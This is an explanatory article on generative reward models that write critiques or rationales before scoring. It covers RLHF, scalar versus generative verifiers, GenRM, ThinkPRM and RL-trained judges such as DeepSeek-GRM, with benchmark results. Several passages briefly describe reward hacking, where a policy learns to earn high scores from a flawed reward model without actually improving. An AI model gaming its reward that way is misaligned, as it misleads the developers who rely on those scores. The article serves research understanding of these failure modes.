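# Generative reward models that reason or critique before scoring

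## What a reward model is and what it means to reason before scoring

A reward model scores or ranks another language model's responses so that developers can select the better ones or train the other model to produce more of them. In reinforcement learning, the model being scored is called the *policy*. Most early reward models read a response and returned a number. Since 2024, many have written something before giving a verdict, such as a critique, a list of criteria or a worked solution. Researchers disagree about how much this writing improves the verdict and what else it changes.

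### Why language models need a scorer

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that this is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but people can compare two answers and pick one, so the OpenAI team based its method on human comparisons. It hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers that the team used to fine-tune GPT-3. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt. Using rankings on about 33,000 prompts, the team trained a reward model to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the policy, the language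 model being trained, to earn higher scores from the reward model. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model stands in for the contractors, who could never have read every response the policy produced in training.

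Reward models have two main uses. The simpler is *best-of-N* selection, which samples N responses to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy doesn't change. An alternative is to take a majority vote over the sampled answers, but as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, voting fails on questions that the policy usually gets wrong, whereas a good reward model can still pick out a single correct answer. However, more samples also mean more chances that some response exploits a flaw in the reward model. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) let reward models choose among up to 32 responses and found that many of them over-optimized on a set of coding problems, meaning that past some point extra candidates made the chosen answer worse.

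The other use is reinforcement learning, as in the last step of RLHF. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely next time. Scoring is much harder here because the policy keeps changing. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the policy's text grows less and less like anything in the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. If the extrapolated scores are wrong, the policy can learn to get high scores without getting any better, which is called *reward hacking*.

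### Scalar reward models

A *scalar reward model* outputs a number without writing any text. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual construction, which replaces the final layers of a language model, used to predict the next token, with a linear layer that produces a single value. The model is trained on prompts, each paired with a response that people (or another model) chose and one that they rejected.

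These data contain comparisons only. Nobody has recorded that a response is worth 4.5. To get from comparisons to numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on the statistics of paired comparisons. It turns the scores $r_a$ and $r_b$ of two responses into a probability:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \text{sigmoid}(r_a - r_b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

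If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 percent. Training lowers the average of $-\log \text{sigmoid}(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. The probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them, and a score of 4.5 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

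*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compares three responses to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. The second is identical except that it replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes it wrong. The third repeats the error and adds a closing phrase about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics. An 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model scored them 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66. By the formula, these scores give the correct response barely more than a 50 percent chance of beating the second and a 45.5 percent chance of beating the third. Liu and colleagues attribute the third response's higher score to its length, which is a reasonable guess but can't be checked from the score alone.

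### One response, two, or several

A *pointwise* judge scores one response at a time, a *pairwise* judge compares two, and a *listwise* judge ranks several that it reads together.

Pointwise scores are the most convenient for reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for each response. But they can miss small differences that are clear when two responses are compared side by side, as Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Pairwise judging catches more of these differences, but the number of comparisons grows quickly, with 16 responses making 120 pairs. The verdicts can also depend on the order in which the responses are shown. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two similar answers and then swapped them, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65 percent of the time and Claude-v1 only 24 percent. The usual remedy is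 to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only when the two verdicts agree, which doubles the number of judgments.

The terms vary a little between papers. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls its DeepSeek-GRM judge pointwise because it gives each response its own score, even though it may read several responses at once.

### Four ways to judge the same pair

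The table shows four forms of judgment for the correct answer about the cat and the longer, wrong one. The numbers in the top row come from RM-Bench, and the other rows are invented for illustration.

| Form of judgment | Correct response | Longer, wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| A bare number | 4.48 | 4.66 |
| A single generated word, in reply to "Is this correct?" | Yes | No |
| A critique, then a written score | "Superposition is the right concept, and the summary is accurate. Score: 9" | "Fluent, but the cat illustrates superposition, not entanglement. Score: 3" |
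| A critique, then a computed number | The same critique, from which a linear layer computes 2.1 | The same critique, from which a linear layer computes −0.7 |

A scalar reward model produces the bare number. *Generative reward models*, which generate their verdict as text, produce the single word and the written score. When the verdict is a single word, a program can use the probability that the model gave to "Yes" as the score, as in next-token verification. For a written score, a program finds the number in the text; DeepSeek-GRM, for example, writes whole numbers from 1 to 10. The last row shows a *hybrid reward model*, which writes a critique and then computes a number from the response and the critique together.

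The *rationale*, the text that comes before the verdict, separates the bottom two rows from the top two. Without one, a model has only a single pass through its layers to notice that "entanglement" is the wrong word. Reasoning before scoring lets the model recall the definition, write it down, and compare the response with it, because each token it writes becomes input for the next. The model may still reason poorly, and a fluent critique can be wrong.

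A reward model that writes critiques can also benefit from repeated runs on the same response, because its sampled critiques differ. A scalar model returns the same number every time, so repeating it gains nothing. DeepSeek-GRM adds up the scores from several sampled critiques. Eight scores from 1 to 10 give a total between 8 and 80, which is a finer scale than a single critique provides, and one flawed critique has less effect on the result.

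### Prompted judges and trained ones

The easiest way to get a judge that writes text is to prompt an existing chat model. Zheng and colleagues named this practice *LLM-as-a-judge* and studied it systematically. They prompted models to compare two answers or grade a single one, sometimes with a reference solution. GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

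The same study found a weakness that much later work has tried to repair. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve some of the problems when asked separately, but the answers it was shown misled it. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning cut the failures to 6, and a reference solution cut them to 3. The sample is tiny and GPT-4 is long out of date, but the result illustrates two of the main ideas in the field, that a judge may be more capable than its immediate verdict shows and that it may do better still when given a reference solution.

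Developers train a generative reward model by changing its weights, using examples for which they know the right verdict, whereas a prompted judge gets only instructions and keeps its weights unchanged. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing generative reward models as explicitly trained to write rationales along with their preference decisions. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained theirs in two stages, first on reasoning written by other models and then by reinforcement learning. For a chat question, the model writes a *rubric* (a list of criteria, such as empathy), assesses both responses against it, and names the better one. For a reasoning question, it solves the problem itself before checking the responses for errors. The boundary between prompted judges and reward models is blurry, though, because developers can use any judge's verdicts as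 training rewards.

### Training with GRPO

Reinforcement learning can train the judge as well as the policy, often with an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO needs a second network, the value model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The model produces a group of outputs for the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation. Each output then gets an advantage,

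$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

and training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and the others less so, with limits on how far the model may move. Suppose a judge writes eight rationales about the same pair of responses and two of them end in the correct verdict. With a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the two correct outputs get +1.73 each and the six wrong ones −0.58. If all eight were right, or all eight wrong, every advantage would be zero and the judge would learn nothing from the pair. When the reward depends on the verdict alone, as here, the method is *outcome-only training*. The quality of the rationale appears nowhere in the formula.

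### The benchmarks

Six test sets supply most of the accuracy figures in this field. *RewardBench* (Lambert and colleagues) tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher in chat, safety and reasoning. Its harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), tests mainly whether a model can find the one right response among four, so guessing earns 25 percent instead of 50. Its domains include factuality and precise instruction following. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers 49 kinds of real user request, using both pairs and lists in which the model must score the best response above all the others. GPT-4 supplied the labels for RMB, and human annotators agreed with them on 75 to 78 percent of a sample, so a high score may partly reflect similarity to GPT-4.

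The other three benchmarks focus on correctness. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices small errors and ignores style. One language model usually writes both the right and the wrong response, each in a short, a long and a formatted version. When the wrong response had the more attractive style, even leading reward models of 2024 averaged 46.6 percent accuracy, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. PPE Correctness, part of the Preference Proxy Evaluations by Frick and colleagues, tests whether a judge can tell right from wrong among 32 responses that one model gave to the same problem. The problems have checkable answers and cover knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests judges on 350 pairs of responses to hard questions, with one correct and one subtly wrong response in each pair. Judges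 that compare responses see each pair in both orders and get no credit if their two verdicts contradict each other. A judge that guesses at random each time would therefore score 25 percent, while a scalar model with random scores would score 50 percent, which matters when comparing the two kinds in the same table.

A reward model's lead of a few points on a benchmark is decent evidence that it will choose better responses in best-of-N sampling, but poor evidence that it will train a better policy. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses on standard tests, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the quality of the choices and the RewardBench 2 score. The link was weak for reinforcement learning. They trained policies against 17 reward models, and those with benchmark scores anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced policies of similar quality. Reward models built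 on a different base model from the policy's did markedly worse, including some with top scores.

### The competing views

According to *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), researchers turned to models that reason in text because scalar models often failed when the data shifted. In its account, researchers then used reinforcement learning to deepen the reasoning, while others fed the written rationale back into a scalar model. All of these approaches still have supporters.

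Some researchers argue that a language model should judge by generating text, since it already does that well. *RRC* (2026) makes this argument and adds that treating the reward as a reasoning problem draws on abilities that a scalar output doesn't use. A more ambitious version of this view is that prompting or imitating good critiques isn't enough, and that judges should learn to reason through reinforcement learning on verdicts whose correctness is known.

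Others disagree with both views and think that a model trained on enough good comparisons to give a score directly is as accurate and needs far less compute. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that a scalar model with 8 billion parameters averaged 83.2 across RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, against 73.0 for GPT-4o as a prompted judge. However, GPT-4o is a 2024 chat model without special training as a judge, so this comparison doesn't test the best reasoning judges. Supporters of hybrid models want both a critique and a computed score, because they think reasoning finds the errors and a computed score expresses small differences better than a written "7". Some researchers think that judges are limited mainly by what they know. They take the drop from 14 failures to 3 in the mathematics trials as evidence that providing reference answers, and tools such as code execution, is a better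 use of effort.

These views differ on five questions. Does reasoning make a judge more accurate on data unlike its training data, where scalar models have often failed? Does it help on every kind of task, or mainly on tasks that require working something out, such as mathematics and code? Do the written reasons explain the verdict, given that outcome-only training would reward a correct verdict whatever reasons came before it? Does a reasoning judge stay accurate when a policy trains against it and has thousands of chances to find responses it misjudges? Is the improvement worth the extra computation of writing a rationale for every response, when a scalar model needs only a single pass?

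## The case for verifying answers by generating text

In *Generative Verifiers* (August 2024), Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argued in detail for judging by generating text. They thought scalar reward models wasted the ability to write that language models learn in pretraining. Prompted judges use that ability, but on reasoning problems they often did worse than scalar models trained for the job. The team therefore trained a model to give its judgments as text. In VentureBeat's *DeepMind's GenRM improves LLM accuracy by having models verify their own outputs*, co-author Rishabh Agarwal called the result "a trained LLM-as-a-Judge on domain-specific verification data" and recommended it wherever prompted models aren't good enough.

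The experiments used problems with checkable answers. Reward models for such problems are usually called *verifiers*, and they estimate the probability that a solution is correct. The scalar verifier was trained on solutions marked correct or incorrect instead of on preference pairs. Its score therefore runs from 0 to 1 and, unlike a Bradley-Terry score, can be interpreted without comparing it to another score.

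### The verdict as a token

The simplest version of the method gives the model a problem $x$ and a candidate solution $y$, followed by a question $I$: "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Fine-tuning raises the probability of "Yes" after correct solutions and of "No" after incorrect ones, with the ordinary next-token loss. The score is then the probability of "Yes":

$$r_{\text{direct}}(x, y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

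Best-of-N selection needs a score that can rank candidates, such as the probability the verifier assigns to "Yes". If the verifier gave only a "Yes" or "No", ten of 16 candidates might get a "Yes", with nothing to separate them. With probabilities, a candidate that scores 0.97 ranks above one that scores 0.91.

Because verdicts and solutions are now both text, one model can learn to produce both. Zhang and colleagues trained on a sum of two losses:

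$$L = L_{\text{verify}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{solve}}$$

Here $L_{\text{verify}}$ is the next-token loss on verdicts, $L_{\text{solve}}$ is the same loss on correct solutions, and $\lambda$ sets how much the solutions count. The team set $\lambda$ to 1/4 for grade-school mathematics and 1/3 for simpler puzzles. With $\lambda$ at zero, the model trained only on verification and was a worse verifier on every task. Too large a $\lambda$ also hurt. Training on written checks also made the model better at solving problems, particularly the puzzles.

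### A rationale, and then 32 of them

In the fuller version, called GenRM-CoT (for "chain of thought"), the prompt "Let's verify step by step" comes first. The verifier writes a rationale $v$ and only then meets the Yes/No question. It does this $K$ times, and the final score is the average:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i, I)$$

Most of the experiments used $K = 32$. The paper calls the averaging method "majority voting", although an average also accounts for confidence, so a score of 0.6 adds less than a score of 0.99.

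In one of the paper's examples, Tim cancels a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month. He replaces it with Netflix for 10 dollars and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost 10 dollars each, at 20 percent off. The candidate solution applies the discount to 10 dollars instead of 20, as if the word "each" were absent, and so gets 8 dollars for the bundle and 42 dollars in savings. The bundle actually costs 16 dollars, which makes Tim's new total 26 dollars and his savings 34.

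The scalar verifier gave this solution a score of 0.9999. The generative verifier checked it line by line, marked the price of the bundle as incorrect, worked out the 16 dollars, traced the error through the rest of the solution and answered "No". Its score, averaged over 32 rationales, was 0.0015. A single confident "Yes" would have added about 0.03 (1/32) to that average, so all 32 rationales must have led to a low probability of "Yes".

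Other cases were closer. In a problem about a songwriter, the solution divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and gets 12 percent, when the right answer is 20. The scalar verifier gave it 0.84 and the generative one 0.25, roughly the score that would result if eight of the 32 rationales had accepted the error. The rationale printed in the paper identifies the mixed-up units and reaches the right verdict, but it also faults an earlier line that had added up the hours correctly.

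### Where the training rationales came from

A verifier needs example rationales to imitate before it can learn to write its own. For the puzzles, which involved sorting words or joining their last letters, a program could write perfect ones. For the mathematics problems, the team used Gemini 1.0 Pro, which had also written the solutions.

When the team asked Gemini to check each solution, they included a reference solution in the prompt, which made the faulty step much easier to find. The reference was any model-written solution that had reached the correct final answer. The team then kept the rationales whose verdict matched the known label. Without the reference, this filter would have let through many bad rationales, because there are only two possible verdicts and a guess is right half the time. The team also dropped every solution on which half or more of the rationales disagreed with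 the automatic answer checker, since the checker might have been wrong or the solution might have reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

The trained verifier has no reference answer for a new problem, but its rationales still contain many lines that begin "Expected Answer", as in the training prompt. The verifier now works out the expected answer itself, which is how it arrived at 16 dollars in the streaming example.

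Both the quality and the number of rationales mattered. Verifiers did significantly better when their training rationales were written with a reference than without one. Training on several rationales per solution also worked better than training on one, probably because different rationales contain different mistakes and the verifier is less likely to learn any one of them.

### The results, and which part produced them

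On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73 percent with a single attempt and 93.4 percent when a generative verifier with 9 billion parameters chose among 16 attempts. The same kind of verifier, still trained only on grade-school problems, raised accuracy on the competition problems of the MATH benchmark from 28 to 44.6 percent by choosing among 32 attempts. These figures are mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old and grade-school word problems no longer separate good models from bad.

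These gains overstate the method's benefit, because they compare an answer the verifier selected with a single unselected attempt. Any competent verifier would produce much of the same gain. The paper's results on four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, include the scalar verifier, so they better show what generation adds. Both verifiers had trained only on grade-school mathematics.

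| MMLU subject | Single attempt | Scalar verifier | Generative verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

In abstract algebra, the scalar verifier alone accounts for 12 of the 16 points of improvement. The generative verifier's lead grows as the subjects get harder, as one would expect if reasoning helps most on unfamiliar material. But MMLU has only about 100 test questions in each of the two hardest subjects, so a three-point lead there is about three questions. The MATH result is more convincing. The generative verifier needed only five attempts per problem to match the scalar verifier's result with 32.

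Nearly all of the generative verifier's advantage appeared when it wrote a rationale before scoring. The ablations (experiments that remove one part at a time) suggest that next-token prediction, which the paper's title emphasizes, contributes very little by itself. Without a rationale, the generative verifier was about as good as the scalar one or slightly better. Even that slight edge may come from its practice in writing solutions, which the scalar verifier didn't have. On college mathematics, one rationale was enough to beat the scalar verifier. On the puzzles, where the training rationales were perfect, the method came close to the best result that any verifier could have achieved with the available attempts.

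Voting added a smaller gain. On GSM8K, averaging over two sampled rationales beat using a single rationale written by always picking the likeliest token, and accuracy kept rising with more votes. Training also helped. Trained Gemma verifiers of every size tested, down to 2 billion parameters, beat the more capable Gemini 1.0 Pro, which was prompted to act as a judge and given the same 32 votes.

The reason to use a Yes/No token is that the model can write out its reasoning before producing it. This takes a lot of computation, since 32 rationales for each of 16 solutions make 512 per problem. Later researchers asked whether the same computation would help more if used to generate extra solutions. Others extended the idea beyond problems with right answers, as Mahan and colleagues did for human preferences later in 2024.

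### Checking every step

The verifiers described so far judge a solution as a whole. A *process reward model* judges each step, which is useful for catching solutions that reach the right answer by a wrong route, and for deciding during a search whether a half-finished solution is worth continuing. But step-level training data takes a lot of labor or computation to produce, because either someone has to label every step, or a computer has to complete the solution many times from each step and count how often the final answer is correct.

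Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, tried to use far fewer labels. They started from models that already write long chains of reasoning, on the theory that such models have most of what a verifier needs. These models were erratic when prompted to act as judges. Changing a few words in the instructions could move their scores by 3 or 4 points. Some ignored the solution and solved the problem from scratch, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens.

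The remedy was a small amount of training. The team took solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people had labeled the individual steps, and had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, critique them step by step and stop at the first error. They kept a critique only if it was in the right format, was no longer than 4,096 tokens and agreed with the human label on every step. They stopped at 1,000 critiques, which covered about 8,000 step labels. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on these took an hour and a half on one graphics processor. The resulting verifier, ThinkPRM, writes its critique and is then asked, "Is the solution correct?" Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

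The table shows results on olympiad problems from ProcessBench, a benchmark of worked solutions with human labels. The scores are F1, which is low if a verifier recognizes only right solutions or only wrong ones. Random guessing gets 39.1.

| Base model | F1 as prompted judge | F1 after training | Unusable outputs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 76.3 | 51.4%, 1.4% |
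| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 73.4 | 18.2%, 1.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 87.3 | 13.3%, 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 73.1 | 7.9%, 15.1% |

Much of what the smallest model learned was to end with a readable verdict. This can't explain all of the improvement, because QwQ gained more than 20 points while its share of unusable outputs nearly doubled. But the prompted scores could also have been higher. When Khalifa and colleagues prompted QwQ to identify the first wrong step before giving its verdict, its score rose from 50.6 to 65.4 without any training.

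### How ThinkPRM compares with scalar verifiers

For comparison, the team trained a scalar verifier from the same base model on all of PRM800K, which has about 712,000 step labels. ThinkPRM beat it by up to 8 points on ProcessBench with roughly 1 percent of the labels. On a sample of 100 MATH problems, ThinkPRM was at least as good at best-of-N selection. It was about 5 points better at guiding a beam search, which repeatedly extends the most promising partial solutions. Although trained only on mathematics, ThinkPRM also led by 8 points on a set of 86 graduate-level physics questions, a difference of about seven questions, and by 4.5 points on programming problems.

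ThinkPRM costs more than its 8,000 labels suggest. Those labels were part of about a million tokens of critique written by a larger model, and others had already paid to train the base models to reason. But that training is paid for only once and the models are free to download, whereas human step labels cost money for every new subject.

Filtering critiques by their final verdict alone, much as in *Generative Verifiers*, left 128,000 for training, but a verifier trained on those was substantially worse than one trained on 65,000 that matched every step label. A critique can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, and a filter that checks only the verdict will keep it. Training on the 65,000 instead of the original 1,000 improved results on MATH but made them worse on other subjects. Perhaps ThinkPRM transfers well partly because training on only 1,000 critiques changed the underlying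 model little.

Khalifa and colleagues also reported some weaknesses in the verifier. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes them less useful for ranking. After it marks one step wrong, it is more likely to mark later steps wrong too. Sampling more critiques helps only up to a point, and eight per solution work about as well as four.

Scalar verifiers can close the gap on mathematics if they have enough data. ProcessBench normally tests whether a verifier can locate the first wrong step, which is harder than giving the overall verdict measured in ThinkPRM's figures. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lists an average F1 of 56.5 for a 7-billion-parameter scalar verifier trained on PRM800K, and 74.3 for a generative verifier of the same size from *GenPRM* (2025), which also runs code to check its steps. But *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B,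 a scalar verifier trained on a much larger supply of automatically produced labels. That verifier struggled when Khalifa and colleagues tried it on programming problems. The advantage of generation seems to lie more in needing fewer labels and coping better with new subjects than in accuracy on mathematics. All three scores are well below the 87.9 that *GPRM* lists for o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model used as a prompted judge, so how well the underlying model reasons may matter more than how it delivers the verdict.

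Later papers have continued to use this approach. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) used ThinkPRM as its state-of-the-art generative baseline. *ScalePRM* (2025) kept the Yes/No question and the prompt "Let's verify step by step" but used no ground-truth labels. *PRO-Step* (2026) extended step checking to answers based on retrieved documents, where each step must follow logically and be supported by the documents.

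### When solutions get long

The best direct comparison of the two approaches comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. They built scalar and generative verifiers on the same base models, with one version of each judging whole solutions and another judging individual steps. In mathematics, as in the earlier papers, generative verifiers chose better answers than scalar ones, and the whole-solution version did slightly better than the step-by-step one. The survey by Liu and colleagues also finds that generative reward models typically beat scalar ones with the same base model on some reasoning tasks, particularly in best-of-N selection and search.

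Across 14 subjects including law and health, the generative recipe from *Generative Verifiers* was the most reliable of the four, while ThinkPRM's generative recipe did worse than even the scalar verifiers. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the solutions. A step-by-step verifier rejects a solution as soon as it finds one bad step, so each extra step is another chance for a false alarm. If it wrongly rejects 2 percent of good steps, independently of one another, it accepts a correct 10-step solution 82 percent of the time, but a correct 40-step solution only 45 percent of the time. They also proved more generally that a step-by-step verifier's error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, under certain assumptions about how its mistakes are related.

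Long solutions also contain more mistakes that the solver later notices and corrects. In ProcessBench, 15.3 percent of solutions have a wrong step but a right final answer, and step-by-step verifiers did particularly badly on these. Someone who only wants the right answer should accept such a solution, but may prefer to reject it if the goal is to teach sound reasoning, at least if the solver never noticed the error.

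ThinkPRM's strict filter may contribute to the problem. A critique of a long solution has to match many step labels, which here come from another language model and are sometimes wrong, so few such critiques pass. The verifier therefore trains mostly on short solutions but is also used on long ones. Subjects where this mismatch was largest tended to show the smallest gains. But when Lee and colleagues cleaned up the labels and loosened the filter, the mismatch hardly shrank and the results didn't improve, so this part of the explanation is still unproven.

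Zhang, Jiao and colleagues kept step-by-step checking but let the verifier see the steps after the one it is judging, along with its own verdicts on earlier steps. In their analysis, showing the later steps cut the share of cases in which the verifier misplaced the first error from 37.6 to 15.7 percent, largely because it stopped penalizing detours that proved useful. The drawback is that a search procedure must finish each candidate solution before it can score the next step. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues also describe ThinkPRM as judging each step from scratch, which is hard to reconcile with its design. ThinkPRM writes one continuous critique in which its earlier verdicts remain visible, and its creators complained that those verdicts influence later ones too much.

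Zhang, Jiao and colleagues finished training their verifier with a round of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, Khalifa and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues used only imitation to train their verifiers to write rationales. A program wrote the example rationales for the puzzles, and a language model wrote the rest. *Generative Verifiers* had already suggested reinforcement learning as a next step in 2024, because it would let a verifier try out its own rationales and keep the ones that work.

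## The case for training judges to reason by reinforcement learning

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a language model that learned to write long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Several research groups soon tried the same training on judges. A preference dataset contains prompts, pairs of responses and a label for the better response in each pair. A program can therefore check a judge's verdict against the label, just as it can check the answer to a mathematics problem. If this training can teach a model to reason about mathematics, it should also be able to teach a model to reason about which response is better.

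RM-R1 (Chen et al.) argues that judging needs this kind of reasoning. A judge has to infer what the user cares about, weigh competing merits, and consider what would happen if the user followed the advice. According to the paper, scalar models can't show this reasoning, and earlier generative judges did it superficially.

The analogy with mathematics is imperfect because a faulty derivation rarely gives the right number, whereas a guess between two responses is right half the time, so training rewards a lot of bad reasoning. This luck should mostly average out over many thousands of pairs, because useless reasoning leads to a wrong verdict as often as a right one. Wrong labels are harder to deal with, and many labels are only the judgment of one person or another model.

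### The common recipe

Five systems from 2025 follow much the same recipe. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek built DeepSeek-GRM, and Chen and colleagues built RM-R1. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced a judge of the same name, RRM for short. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained judges at Meta, and Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-RM*, did so at Georgia Tech and Amazon. (Branch-and-rethink models, which *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* puts in the same family, came later.)

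| System | Starting model | Rationales to imitate first | Labeled examples for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | Gemma-2-27B | 186,000 from DeepSeek-V2.5 | 237,000 |
| RM-R1 | Qwen-2.5-Instruct, 7B to 32B | 8,700 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 | 64,000 |
| RRM | R1-distilled Qwen, 7B to 32B | None | 420,000 |
| J1 | Llama, 8B and 70B | None | 22,000 |
| Think-RM | Llama, under 10B | The longest correct ones from a reasoning model | About 6,000 in total |

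In the optional first stage, the judge learns the format and some habits of reasoning by imitating a stronger model's rationales. RRM's developers skipped this stage because ready-made rationales for judging were hard to find. Chen and colleagues skipped it for some versions of RM-R1, whose starting models had already imitated R1's reasoning on other tasks.

In the second stage, the judge writes several judgments of the same pair, a program checks each verdict, and GRPO updates the judge. Suppose six of eight judgments are correct. If a correct judgment earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct judgment then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.43 = +0.58, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.75)/0.43 = −1.73. Each wrong judgment therefore has three times the weight of a correct one, because GRPO gives more weight to each instance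 of the rarer outcome.

Every token in a judgment gets that judgment's advantage $A$. If $\rho$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, training raises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\epsilon,\ 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

averaged over all the tokens. RM-R1 uses $\epsilon = 0.2$. If a token in one of the six correct judgments had a probability of 0.50, the judge gains by raising it to 0.60 but gains nothing by going further. In a wrong judgment, the same token's probability would fall toward 0.40. A separate penalty discourages the judge from drifting too far from the model it started as. Liu and colleagues needed a strong one. With a weaker penalty, DeepSeek-GRM tended to collapse on some kinds of prompt, including ordinary chat.

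Some systems give a wrong verdict a reward of 0 and others give it −1, but under GRPO this shouldn't matter. With −1, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.87 and the advantages are again +0.58 and −1.73. Yet when Whitehouse and colleagues compared the two for J1, the version with negative rewards scored 2.6 points lower on RM-Bench, 2.9 points higher on JudgeBench and 6.3 points lower on a set of 205 pairs about following detailed instructions. They concluded that negative rewards hurt slightly. Unless the two versions handled unreadable verdicts differently, these gaps are more likely to be mostly chance variation between training runs, which is a reason to be wary of other differences of two or three points.

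### Criteria the judge writes for itself

DeepSeek-GRM starts each judgment by writing *principles*, the criteria it will apply to the given prompt and responses. Liu and colleagues got the idea from a preliminary test on RewardBench's difficult chat questions. Gemma-2-27B, prompted as a judge, scored 59.1 percent without principles, 64.0 with its own, and 68.0 with GPT-4o's principles, filtered to keep those that had led to correct verdicts. GPT-4o scored 76.1 percent without principles, 75.9 with its own unfiltered ones, and 77.8 with the filtered ones. The filtered scores show how much good principles could help, but a judge working alone couldn't apply this filter because it requires the correct answers to the test questions.

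Liu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train the judge to write the principles itself, critique the responses by them, and score each response. The judge receives a reward of +1 if it scores the best response strictly higher than all the others, and −1 otherwise. Without principles, its average over four test sets fell from 69.9 to 67.5. DeepSeek-GRM's learned principles also helped GPT-4o, which scored 78.1 on the difficult chat questions when it judged by them, slightly better than with the filtered principles.

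DeepSeek-GRM adds up scores from several sampled critiques, some of which will be poor. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a *meta reward model* to predict whether a critique reached the right verdict, and they add up scores only from the half it rates highest.

| Sampled critiques | Average, all voting | Average, better half voting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

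Filtering eight critiques helped more than sampling 24 extra ones. The best result beat GPT-4o's 71.3 and the 70.5 scored by Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a much larger scalar model. On RewardBench, voting over 32 judgments from the 27-billion-parameter judge did as well as a single judgment from a 671-billion-parameter version. However, this comparison overstates the benefit of voting because the larger version was not trained with reinforcement learning.

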